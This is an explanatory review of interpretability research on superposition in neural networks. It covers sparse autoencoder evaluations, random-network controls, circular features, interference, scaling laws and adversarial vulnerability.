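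These distinctions reflect differences in the model's predictions. The tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so after a single digit the next token is unlikely to be another digit, and the entry for digits makes digit tokens less likely than the entry for letters does. The model had evidently learned a difference that the researchers hadn't thought of. But if each difference in the predictions deserves its own entry, it is hard to say where the splitting should stop.

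Bricken and colleagues suspect that an unlimited list would settle on an ideal set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters. A short list would then summarize them with one entry per cluster, and its exact length would matter less than it seems. This would make SAEs more useful as tools but wouldn't help much with counting the true features, because the number in each cluster remains unknown.

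### When a long list combines shorter ones

The idea of splitting is based on the assumption that longer lists of features are more detailed. Leask and colleagues argue that they can also be less fundamental. In their example, a network represents three colours and three shapes, and every input shows one shape in one colour. A list of six entries, one for each colour and each shape, can describe any input with two entries, such as "blue" and "square". A list of nine can have one entry for each combination, such as "blue square".

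The sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations over the six features. Suppose the six features are perpendicular vectors of length 1. A blue square is then a vector of length √2. Describing it with two entries adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty, while a single "blue square" entry adds only √2, about 1.41. The network represents only six features, with no overlap, but the nine combinations would look like superposition because they are nine readable, overlapping directions in a six-dimensional space. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, the SAE could list 10,000 combinations of 200 features.

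Steering can't distinguish a network that represents "blue square" separately from one that represents only "blue" and "square". Adding the "blue square" direction to the activations adds both blue and square, so either network would respond as if it had seen a blue square. Finding an SAE latent that activates only on blue squares doesn't distinguish them either, because the SAE's encoder has a ReLU. It can add up "blue" and "square", subtract a constant and produce a signal only when both are present.

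Some entries in real SAEs suggest this explanation. One of Bricken and colleagues' longer lists has more than a hundred entries for the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematical writing. They note that one might describe such entries by just a token and a context.

To look for such combinations directly, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions of an SAE for GPT-2 Small. The meta-SAE described each direction as a sum of about four out of 2,304 "meta-latents". The direction for Albert Einstein was a mixture of science, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The meta-latents resembled the directions of a smaller SAE trained on the activations themselves, which suggests that the larger SAE had partly recombined directions the smaller one already contained.

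Given only the descriptions of an entry's parts, a language model picked the right entry out of five in 73% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. The result is less impressive because the four wrong answers were random entries, much like the decoys in Arora and colleagues' test of word senses.

The decomposition is also far from complete, since the meta-latents explain only about 55% of the variance of the 49,152 directions. And there are 2,304 meta-latents, three times the layer's 768 dimensions, though Leask and colleagues chose that number too. If they were all independent features, even the meta-latents would need superposition, whereas the 200 meta-atoms for the word vectors could have fitted into 300 dimensions without overlapping.

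### Does superposition need a final list?

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units can't be divided further. They conclude that SAEs don't find such a set, and are unsure whether one exists. They recommend that researchers choose the number of directions an SAE learns to suit the task.

One can accept all of this and still defend superposition, because the hypothesis requires only that there be more features than dimensions. Showing this doesn't take a complete list of features or full agreement on which ones count as separate. The layer studied by Bricken and colleagues has 512 dimensions, so 513 features would be enough, and their list has 3,636 entries, most of them apparently readable.

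The defence works only if enough of the entries represent distinct features rather than combinations of a few shared ones. The best evidence for this comes from Leask and colleagues, who took entries from an SAE with 1,536 entries and added them one at a time to an SAE with 768. Adding an entry should improve the reconstruction if its information is new, and worsen it if the smaller SAE already contains that information.

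Adding a direction from the larger SAE to the smaller one tended to improve reconstruction when that direction had a cosine below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE. Of the larger SAE's 1,536 directions, 657 met this condition. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure" and has a cosine of only about 0.3 with its closest counterparts in the smaller SAE. Together with the smaller SAE's 768 directions, these 657 make 1,425 directions in a space of 768 dimensions.

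The cosine test alone could count a combination of existing entries as new. For example, a direction that combines three perpendicular entries equally has a cosine of only 1/√3, or about 0.58, with each of them. But adding a combination to an SAE that already has its parts should increase the error, and the error usually fell, so the 657 are unlikely to all be combinations.

The smaller SAE may still have missed this information for reasons other than a shortage of dimensions. It used only about 35 entries per token, because the penalty discourages more, and its training may not have found the best 768 directions. If the layer had 768 features or fewer, a perfect SAE of that length could list them all, but nobody knows how close the real one came to doing so.

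SAEs may also find directions that are easy to separate and miss the ones that matter most to the network. The co-author who regretted the estimate of 100,000 features said in his later comments on the Conjecture report that he expected this, and that SAE entries were probably too fine-grained. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) also describes redundancy among the entries, which would inflate a count of features, and hidden polysemanticity, which would make the count too low.

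The ablation and steering experiments show that models use some of these directions, and several groups have found readable directions in very different networks. The evidence that networks represent more features than they have dimensions is weaker, because it depends on counting thousands of readable dictionary entries as separate features. Readability also needs a baseline, since *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports broadly similar SAE quality scores for trained transformers and transformers with random weights.

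## Control experiments: random networks and random directions

A readable SAE entry doesn't have to reflect anything the network learned. The property it responds to may already be obvious in the text, or the SAE may produce readable entries from almost any data. A control for these possibilities has to remove learning from one part of the experiment and leave the rest unchanged. Researchers have done this by training SAEs on networks with random weights, and by training SAEs in which some weights stay random.

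The text alone can explain much of why SAE directions are easy to interpret. Even with random weights, a language model gives the token "Stark" the same vector every time, so an SAE can easily find a direction that is active on "Stark" and little else. People will find that direction easy to interpret.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. (Some later papers cite their work under the title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.) Each SAE had 64 entries per dimension and used 32 of them for each token. They compared five versions of each model:

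- the ordinary trained model
- the model at step 0, with the random weights it had before training
- a model with random numbers in place of every weight, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same kind of random model, but with the trained token vectors left in place
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so that "Stark" never has the same vector twice

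The version with fresh noise shows how the measurements look when the SAE gets no consistent information about the text.

The readability score is based on descriptions that the language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote for 100 randomly chosen entries per SAE. The model was then given passages with some tokens marked and judged from the description whether those tokens activate the entry. The score is the chance that it ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

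In Pythia 6.9B, the readability scores for the trained model and the random models overlapped, while those for the noise version stayed near 0.5. The SAEs also reconstructed activations about as well for random models as for trained ones in many settings. In Pythia 1B, even an SAE with two entries per dimension got similar readability scores, although it reconstructed activations much less accurately. A high average readability score therefore doesn't show that the network learned anything, or even that the SAE is good.

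The difference between trained and random networks was clearer in small models, because the random versions of Pythia 70M scored relatively low. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues, whose automated scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Another group had found that SAEs extract much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because its rare elements, such as the word "serendipitous", tend to be meaningful in themselves. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight fork isn't necessarily rare.

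They also found that one measurement, the entropy of each entry's activations over different tokens, does separate trained from random models. An entry active on a single token has an entropy of zero, and one equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, while in random models it stayed low because most entries responded to one token or a few. High entropy alone isn't evidence of abstract features, since the noise version had it in every layer. But the trained model also had entries that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions, as one would expect of abstract features.

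### Whether the superposition comes from the text

Heap and colleagues considered two reasons why random networks might do so well. The input may already be in superposition, which random layers preserve, or random layers may amplify superposition or even create it.

Preservation is easy to show for a layer that only multiplies by a matrix. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a long list of mostly zero feature strengths and the columns of D are the features' directions. A random matrix W turns x into

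Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z.

The strengths in z are unchanged, and each feature simply has a new direction.

To test layers with a nonlinear function, Heap and colleagues used artificial data built from known directions, as the Conjecture researchers had. They passed the data through a small untrained MLP and trained SAEs on its inputs and outputs. Nobody knows the true directions after the MLP, so they measured how sparsely an SAE could describe the vectors at a given accuracy. As a control, they used Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread but no underlying features.

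The SAEs described the artificial data far more sparsely than the noise before the MLP, but the difference was much smaller after it. The outputs of an untrained MLP were fairly sparse whatever the input, and real word vectors also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through one. If an SAE can describe activations sparsely, that is therefore weak evidence that training packed features into them. Heap and colleagues do not determine which of the two explanations accounts for the results from random transformers.

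If SAE entries from a random transformer are readable because the network preserves the structure of its input, then the network still has superposition. Pythia 6.9B with random token vectors gives each of about 50,000 tokens its own direction in 4,096 dimensions. These directions are nearly perpendicular and only one is active at a time, so an SAE that lists them is correct. But the network didn't learn this arrangement, and its later layers do nothing useful with it. Comparing a trained network with a random one therefore tests whether training produces the readable entries, but can't settle whether directions overlap.

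### When the true features are known

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested whether SAEs find the right directions in data known to be in superposition. They built 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 random directions, with an average of 20 active in each. They gave each SAE the correct number of dictionary entries and the correct number of active entries.

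The four SAE types tested differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries for each vector. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some vectors can use more entries than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each entry, and Matryoshka arranges its entries in a hierarchy.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none. BatchTopK, for example, found only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one in 16 vectors and the rarest in one in 300,000. All four types then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

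This is a severe test. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1. If 20 features are on at strength 1, the false reading for an absent feature is therefore typically about 0.1 × √20, or 0.45. If these errors are roughly normal, about 40 of the 3,180 absent features read higher than 1, the value a present feature would have without interference. The same calculation for an SAE with 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions and 160 active features gives only about five. SAEs may therefore do better on real models than these percentages suggest.

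However, TopK's success with equally common features shows that the data contained enough information to recover them. The experiment also shows, more narrowly, that an SAE can explain most of the variance with the wrong directions. The loss of rare features matters especially because superposition depends on them.

### SAEs with random parts

In a real model the true directions are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that could learn less. Their main experiments used layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 entries for 2,304 dimensions. They built three baselines:

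- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change. The SAE can learn only when to use each one and how strongly.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions but can adjust them, as long as each keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- The frozen encoder has random weights for detecting when an entry should be active. The SAE can learn only the thresholds and the directions it uses for reconstruction.

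To measure how readable the entries were, the researchers had one language model describe each entry and another guess from the description which passages activate it. Random guessing scores 0.5. Fully trained SAEs scored 0.90, and the soft-frozen version scored 0.87 or 0.88 (the abstract and the main text differ). The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its entries scoring above 0.7.

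The probing test measured how well a classifier could recognize a concept, such as positive sentiment or a particular language, from the single entry that best distinguished texts with the concept from texts without it. For the editing test, they copied some of the entries' values from one city to another, for example from Tokyo to Paris. A perfect edit changes the model's output for the country of Paris to Japan but keeps its output for the language as French. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving the others unchanged.

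| SAE version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

These figures are averages of three training runs for BatchTopK with 160 active entries. The paper's abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the baseline score for probing comes from the frozen decoder, while the other two come from the soft-frozen decoder. No single baseline did that well on all three tests.

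The trained SAEs also outperformed the controls more often than the abstract suggests. Across two models, three layers and two SAE types, their advantage was statistically significant in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. They reconstructed activations better in all 30.

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name implies. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of up to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 with each other, so 0.6 with a real feature is a strong match. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random starting direction has practically no chance of having a cosine of 0.8 or more with a given feature, but an entry can be useful and readable with a much looser match. Requiring a cosine of at least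 0.95 to the starting point still allows a cosine of about 0.31 with a perpendicular feature, and at that setting the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68.

The frozen decoder is a cleaner control, and its probing result is more troubling. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such scores to the number of random directions. Among tens of thousands, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and the test picks the best.

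The editing test has a different weakness, which is that an edit that changes nothing scores about half the maximum because it leaves all the other facts intact. In Llama 3 8B, one frozen SAE failed completely, explaining none of the variance and scoring 0.50 for probing. It still scored 0.485 for editing, while the fully trained SAE scored 0.527. The gap between those two editing scores is too small for the test to show much about either kind of SAE.

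### What learned directions add

The reconstruction results are the best evidence in these experiments that trained SAEs find something real. As a baseline, random directions should explain roughly 41% of a vector's squared length even on data with no structure. For any given vector in 2,304 dimensions, the squared cosines with the 160 best-aligned of 73,728 random directions add up to about S = 0.69. A sum of these directions, weighted by their cosines and suitably scaled, explains roughly S/(1 + S) of the vector's squared length.

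In Gemma, the frozen decoder with evenly spread random directions explained 43% of the variance. For Llama 3 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions and an SAE with 131,072 entries, the same estimate gives 30%, and the measured value was 27%. The SAEs with frozen decoders evidently got most of their accuracy from the number of directions available. The trained SAEs explained 85% and 81%, more than random directions can account for.

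Some of the improvement might come from simple properties of the activations, such as varying more along some directions than others. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also drew random directions from a distribution with the same variances and correlations as the activations. This raised the frozen decoder's explained variance in Gemma to 57%, still well below 85%.

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) describe similar evidence from earlier work in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*. SAE directions compressed activations more efficiently than principal components (the perpendicular directions along which data vary most) or random directions with matched variances and correlations. They regard this as strong evidence that sparse sums of directions fit the data well, but not as a guarantee that people can interpret those directions.

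The three colours in a plane show why this comparison is useful. If only one colour is on at a time and all three are equally common, the points form three arms at 120 degrees. Their variance is the same in every direction, as in a round cloud of noise, so principal components can't distinguish the arms from the cloud. But with a list of three directions, one along each arm, any point on the arms can be described with one number, while describing a point in the cloud usually takes two.

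Better compression answers the objection that SAEs find structure in anything. It doesn't show how many features there are, because clusters or combinations of features would also make a long list efficient.

### Weak measurements and absent superposition

Neither control study shows or claims that trained models lack superposition. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained transformers than in random ones.

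The artificial data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, so superposition was present by construction, yet three of the four SAE types missed nearly all of it. An SAE can therefore fail even when superposition exists. It can also score well on a network that learned nothing, so common SAE scores are a poor guide to whether a network has learned features in superposition.

The controls weaken arguments for superposition that rely on long lists of readable entries, such as those for Claude 3 Sonnet. If SAEs with largely random parts can also produce such lists, a list's length is weak evidence of how many features the network learned.

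Causal experiments are harder to dismiss, but a random network can't serve as their control because its predictions are already meaningless. Random directions in the trained network make a better control. For the Arabic-script entry, one could take an entry from a frozen-decoder SAE that is also active mostly on Arabic text, subtract its direction, and check whether predictions of Arabic characters get worse by as much. A similar control for the 657 entries that Leask and colleagues counted as new information would add entries with random directions to the smaller SAE and measure how often the error falls.

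### Days and months on a circle

Even an SAE that finds real structure can give a misleading count of features if some of them need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) looked for such features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The paper defines a feature as irreducible if no change of axes splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. A feature combining latitude and longitude would be reducible if the two varied independently. A feature made up of separate directions for dog breeds would also be reducible, since only one breed is present at a time.

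Engels and colleagues grouped SAE entries that pointed in similar directions and examined the part of the activations that each group reconstructs. In one group from GPT-2, the days of the week lay in order around a circle. Two other groups showed the same pattern for the months and for the years of the 20th century. When the researchers ranked 1,000 groups automatically by how irreducible they seemed, these three came 9th, 15th and 28th.

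To find out whether models use such circles, the researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months correctly, while Llama answered 29 and 143. The researchers then moved the activation for the starting day to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of that activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one for the other day. A circle found with the SAE worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the days.

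Positions between the days were also meaningful. In Mistral, phrases for very late on Monday fell closer to Tuesday than Monday itself did. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days correctly, so a model may not be able to use a readable structure for a task.

These results make it risky to count one feature per direction. An SAE may use seven or more entries for the days of the week, although their circle takes up only two dimensions. If a layer with 768 dimensions contained only 300 such circles, they would fit into 600 dimensions without overlap, but an SAE with entries for eight points on each circle would list 2,400 directions. The curve detectors that Gorton found in InceptionV1 raised the same problem for a continuous property of images.

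Circular features are still compatible with superposition. Engels and colleagues propose a revised hypothesis in which activations are still sums of many more features than the layer has dimensions, but each feature can occupy its own small subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others. Under this hypothesis, the fair test of superposition is whether the features' dimensions add up to more than the layer's.

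Nobody knows how much this would reduce existing counts. Engels and colleagues found few circular features that they could interpret, and they aren't sure whether such features are rare or their method misses them. They also had to relax their definition for real data, so irreducibility is a matter of degree. They call their evidence for the revised hypothesis preliminary.

### The verdict of a 2026 survey

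*Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". The survey cites as supporting evidence that many SAE entries are easier to interpret than neurons and that some of these entries influence a model's behaviour. But it notes that polysemantic neurons can have other causes, and that methods such as SAEs can recover interpretable features even without superposition.

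It also describes a problem that comparisons with random networks don't address. SAEs trained on the same activations but with different random starting weights often share fewer than half their entries. Common, clear features tend to reappear, while rare or context-specific ones vary a great deal. Broader groups of related entries may be more stable.

Part of the difficulty is that when the directions in a dictionary overlap strongly, several sparse combinations can produce the same activation, so the data may not determine which one is right. According to the survey, strong overlap is likely in large language models. The artificial-data experiments suggest that SAEs are least reliable at finding rare features, which probably make up most of any list of features longer than the number of dimensions.

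## Interference: does overlap have the effects the theory predicts?

Overlapping directions should cause errors of a predictable size. If the directions of two features have a cosine of 0.2, raising one feature by 5 units should raise the other's readout by 1 unit, and if the cosine is −0.2, it should lower that readout by 1. Polysemantic neurons don't allow such exact predictions, and they can have many causes besides superposition. Testing for interference also requires only a few known directions, whereas counting features requires a reliable list of them, which SAEs may not provide.

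In the toy networks, however, a ReLU and a negative bias removed small false readings, so one slight overlap may have no visible effect in a real network either. Errors should appear mainly when an overlap is large or when many small overlaps shift a reading in the same direction.

### Fifty thousand tokens in 768 dimensions

If tokens count as features, they are the easiest features to find in a language model. GPT-2 Small scores each of its roughly 50,000 possible next tokens by taking the dot product of its final activations with that token's vector. These vectors have only 768 dimensions, so many of them must overlap.

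Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, treat such cases as clear examples of superposition. They point out that Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096 numbers, and that the image classifier ResNet-18 scores 1,000 kinds of object from 512. They conclude that superposition is the norm in widely used networks.

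But composition could also explain how a model tells tokens apart. Sixteen yes-or-no properties have 65,536 combinations, enough to give every GPT-2 token its own code. If each code is a vector with +1 for yes and −1 for no, its dot product is 16 with itself and at most 14 with any other code, so the right token always gets the highest score. The model would have 16 perpendicular features and about 50,000 overlapping token vectors.

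A compact code limits which predictions a model can make. Suppose four tokens mean "red square", "red circle", "blue square" and "blue circle", and the model has one property for colour and one for shape. It can't make "red square" and "blue circle" both more likely than the other two. Those two tokens have opposite vectors, so their scores always add up to zero, as do those of the other two. Asking which groups of tokens a model can make likely together is therefore better than asking whether it can tell tokens apart. The more freely it can combine them, the harder it is to explain its token vectors with a few shared properties.

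### What overlap should cost a model

As language models grow, their prediction loss falls along a fairly regular curve. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) propose that interference explains much of this curve. A wider model has more room for its features, so they overlap less and cause smaller errors.

Liu and his co-authors started from the toy networks that compress a list of features through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. They gave 1,000 features different frequencies and varied the number of dimensions from 10 to 100. They controlled superposition by adjusting weight decay, which normally shrinks a network's weights a little at each training step. Under strong decay, the network represented only about as many features as it had dimensions, mainly the most common ones. They call this weak superposition. When they instead pushed the vector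 for each feature towards a length of 1, the network represented nearly all the features, which they call strong superposition.

In weak superposition, the loss comes from the features the network drops. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1. The total frequency of the dropped features is then roughly proportional to 1/m^(α−1), where m is the number of dimensions. At α = 1.5, doubling m lowers the loss by about 29%.

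In strong superposition, doubling the width m roughly halved the loss for many different frequency distributions. When one feature is active, the false reading it causes in another is their overlap, so the squared error is the overlap squared. If v and w are vectors of length 1 and we turn the axes so that w lies along one of them, their overlap is v's component along that axis. The squares of v's m components add up to 1, so if v is equally likely to point in any direction, each square averages 1/m. Doubling m therefore halves the average squared error. In 768 dimensions that average is 0.0013, which corresponds to a typical overlap of 0.036.

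If some features are much more common than others, the common ones overlap less, and the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(2(α−1)), which can be faster than 1/m.

To see whether real models behave this way, Liu and colleagues examined four families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with sizes from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They scaled each token's output vector to length 1 and averaged the squared overlaps between different tokens. The average fell roughly as 1/m. They then fitted the models' losses with the formula

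L = C/mᵃ + L₀,

where L₀ covers whatever doesn't depend on model size, such as the unpredictability of language itself. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. For DeepMind's Chinchilla models they derived an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results. Both are close to the predicted 1, though each falls short by at least twice its stated uncertainty.

### Other ways to get an exponent near 1

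The measured overlap could hardly have been much lower, because the square of the Welch bound is also a lower limit on the average squared overlap. For GPT-2 Small this limit is 0.00128, and random vectors average 0.00130. A result near 1/m therefore shows that the token vectors spread fairly evenly over the available dimensions. A compact code of 768 independent yes-or-no properties would give the same average.

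The loss is better evidence because geometry alone doesn't determine it. Liu and colleagues found that token frequencies follow a power law with α close to 1. If models of width m dropped the rarest of 50,000 tokens, the resulting loss would be roughly proportional to ln(50,000/m). Doubling the width from 768 to 1,536 would then lower this loss by only 17%, whereas an exponent of 0.91 implies a drop of 47%. The data therefore fit strong superposition better than weak superposition, but a real model's loss may have causes that neither version of the toy network includes.

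Designers usually make wider models deeper too, so an exponent near 1 for loss against width could reflect the usual proportions of models. A transformer's parameter count is roughly proportional to its depth times the square of its width. Liu and colleagues obtained Chinchilla's 0.88 by multiplying 0.35, the exponent for loss against parameter count, by 2.52, the exponent for parameter count against width. If loss depended only on the number of parameters, the exponent for width would be 0.35 × 2 = 0.70 with depth fixed and 0.35 × 3 = 1.05 with depth increasing in proportion to width.

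Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, varied depth and width separately in language models of 152 shapes, with 12 parameter budgets from 300,000 to 50 million. The best depth grew roughly as the parameter count to the power 0.46. In models with these proportions, the parameter count would grow as width to the power 3.7, so the same 0.35 would give an exponent of about 1.3 for width. These models are far smaller than Chinchilla, so the 1.3 is only an illustration of how much the exponent for width depends on depth.

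Liu and colleagues suggest that the loss has one part due to limited width and another due to limited depth. They argue that the two parts should be similar in size in well-proportioned models, so the total would still fall roughly as 1/m. This is consistent with their theory, but it means we can't tell from the fitted exponent how much of the loss comes from interference.

Averaging can produce the same curve. If m units each make an independent, noisy estimate of the same quantity, the squared error of their average is proportional to 1/m. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier model of this kind but consider it less relevant to language models because it assumes the network has more parameters than necessary.

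Liu and colleagues also admit that treating tokens as features is "naive". If tokens were the only features, the loss due to limited width would disappear once a model had as many dimensions as tokens. Researchers could test this with little compute by using models that read text one byte at a time, which need only 256 tokens. However, if the loss kept falling beyond 256 dimensions, that would count only against the version of the theory in which tokens are the features, because Liu and colleagues allow that language may have many more independent features than the vocabulary has tokens.

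### Steering with unrelated features

A more direct test is to change one feature and see whether an unrelated one changes too. Gong, Lai and colleagues did this in *Signal in the Noise* (2025) with Pythia 70M and GPT-2 Small, using SAEs with 32,768 entries per layer. They measured interference as the cosine between the directions of two entries.

To find entries with unrelated meanings, they had a language model describe each entry, then used a second model to measure how similar the descriptions were. They grouped similar entries and paired each target (180 randomly chosen entries in Pythia and 480 in GPT-2) with entries from other groups. For each pair, they pushed the activations along the non-target entry's direction and measured how far the next-token predictions moved towards the tokens that most strongly activate the target.

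The predictions moved further when the two directions overlapped more. The pattern remained when Gong and colleagues used a stricter test for unrelated meanings, and when they controlled statistically for any remaining similarity. The effect was much weaker in GPT-2 Small than in Pythia.

This confirms that the rest of the network doesn't filter out all the interference. It is weaker evidence for superposition, because a push would affect features whose directions aren't perpendicular to each other even in a layer with fewer features than dimensions.

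The largest overlaps in the experiment, with cosines above 0.4, were far larger than crowding would normally produce. Pythia 70M has 512 dimensions, in which random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04. Two entries with ten times that overlap probably share a component, such as a grammatical property missing from their written descriptions.

Gong and colleagues looked for hidden connections of this kind. They collected 459,229 pairs that had similar counterparts in both models, whose directions had a cosine above 0.4, and whose descriptions had little in common. Two language models judged whether the meanings might be connected in a less obvious way, and at least one of them found a plausible connection in 27.7% of pairs. For 3,800 pairs, the researchers then added a comparison pair whose descriptions were equally dissimilar but whose directions overlapped much less. A language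 model asked which pair was more closely related chose the one with more overlap 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

One pair of overlapping features linked Beethoven with expressions of frustration. Both judges called the pair unrelated, but Gong and colleagues suggest that texts about Beethoven often mention his deafness and suffering. They conclude, in a one-page summary for the ICLR 2026 conference, that superposition in large language models "is NOT random". The result also fits composition, in which related features overlap because they share simpler parts. In the toy networks, features that occurred together tended to be nearly perpendicular, so overlap caused by a shortage of dimensions should be most common between features that rarely occur together.

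The researchers also tested whether these patterns carry over to larger models. They collected text snippets that strongly activate the interfering entries in both small models, and put them in front of prompts for three larger models. An attempt succeeded if tokens of the target kind, such as place names, rose into the larger model's 30 most likely predictions. The table gives the success rates.

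| Target | Model | Text for strongly overlapping entries | Text for weakly overlapping entries | Random text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 19.6% | 18.2% |
| Locations | Gemma 2 9B | 12.7% | 11.4% | 10.7% |
| Locations | Llama 3.1 70B | 28.2% | 23.1% | 24.5% |
| Numbers | Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9% | 32.9% | 30.6% |
| Numbers | Gemma 2 9B | 29.9% | 30.6% | 27.2% |
| Numbers | Llama 3.1 70B | 8.9% | 6.7% | 7.1% |
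| Science | Llama 3.1 8B | 20.1% | 19.0% | 17.9% |
| Science | Gemma 2 9B | 20.4% | 19.3% | 20.2% |
| Science | Llama 3.1 70B | 48.2% | 43.6% | 42.2% |

Text for strongly overlapping entries always did better than random text, but the advantage ranged from less than half a percentage point to six points. In two of the nine rows, text for weakly overlapping entries did even better. Gong and colleagues found no clear transfer for several other kinds of token.

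The results were less consistent in the small models, where the researchers had measured the overlaps. Text for strongly overlapping entries succeeded less often than random text for numbers in GPT-2 Small (30.3% versus 34.7%) and for science in Pythia (23.1% versus 28.6%). If interference caused the successes in the larger models, the effect should be at least as reliable in the small ones.

Another method raises a similar doubt. Gong and colleagues calculated how the activations would have to change to favour one of an entry's typical tokens, and pushed them that way instead of along the entry's own direction. The effects were about ten times as large but hardly depended on the overlap between the entries. Overlap between SAE directions also doesn't explain why pushing towards the target's own tokens worked less well than pushing towards those of interfering entries.

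### How small changes can add up

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network get it wrong. For instance, a classifier might label a photo of a truck as a car after a change that people can't see. Superposition could make such attacks possible because an attacker can make many small interferences add up, which rarely happens in ordinary inputs.

Suppose 1,000 features have directions of length 1, spread evenly over 100 dimensions, and each feature is read out linearly. The squares of one feature's overlaps with all 1,000 directions, including its own, add up to 1,000/100 = 10. If the attacker changes every feature in proportion to its overlap with the target, and the whole change has length 1, the target's readout moves by √10, or about 3.2. The same-sized change to the target feature alone moves the readout by 1. In general, the attacker's possible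 gain is the square root of the number of features per dimension, so it is 1, meaning no advantage, when each feature has its own perpendicular dimension.

Elhage and colleagues found in 2022 that their toy networks' vulnerability to adversarial attacks rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and that it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They were cautious about real networks, but noted that a "superposition maximalist" could use this result to explain why adversarial examples exist and why the same one often fools several networks.

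Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions and a more standard attack. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip when the features formed opposite pairs. They also tested the reverse direction through adversarial training, which includes attacked inputs in the training data. The resulting networks were harder to fool and represented fewer features per dimension.

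These more robust networks were often harder to fool than one would expect from their number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, features overlapped about half as much on average in the robust one.

Stevinson and colleagues studied the arrangement more closely in a small network whose inputs provide evidence for several classes. The right answer is the class with the most evidence, so they could check whether an altered input still belonged to its original class. They calculated from the weights which small change to an input would be most effective at changing the network's answer, then ran a standard attack that searches for such a change step by step. The calculated change and the one the attack found had an average cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97,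 depending on network size. When they gave every class its own dimension, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

Their experiment also suggests why one attack can fool different networks. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks trained from different starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When the inputs were strongly correlated, the networks arranged the classes in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

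### Attacks on real image classifiers

In real networks, researchers can't read the amount of superposition from the weights. Gorton and Lewis used the reconstruction error of SAEs as a proxy, assuming that activations are harder to reconstruct when more features overlap. They compared versions of ResNet-18 with different amounts of adversarial training on ImageNet. At the same number of active entries, SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately.

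Gorton and Lewis couldn't think of any change other than reduced superposition that would lower the SAEs' reconstruction error. But adversarial training might make a network ignore fine detail, and less detailed activations could be easier to reconstruct whether or not features overlap. In the experiments with artificial data, SAEs explained most of the variance while missing nearly all the true directions, so their reconstruction error is a doubtful measure of superposition.

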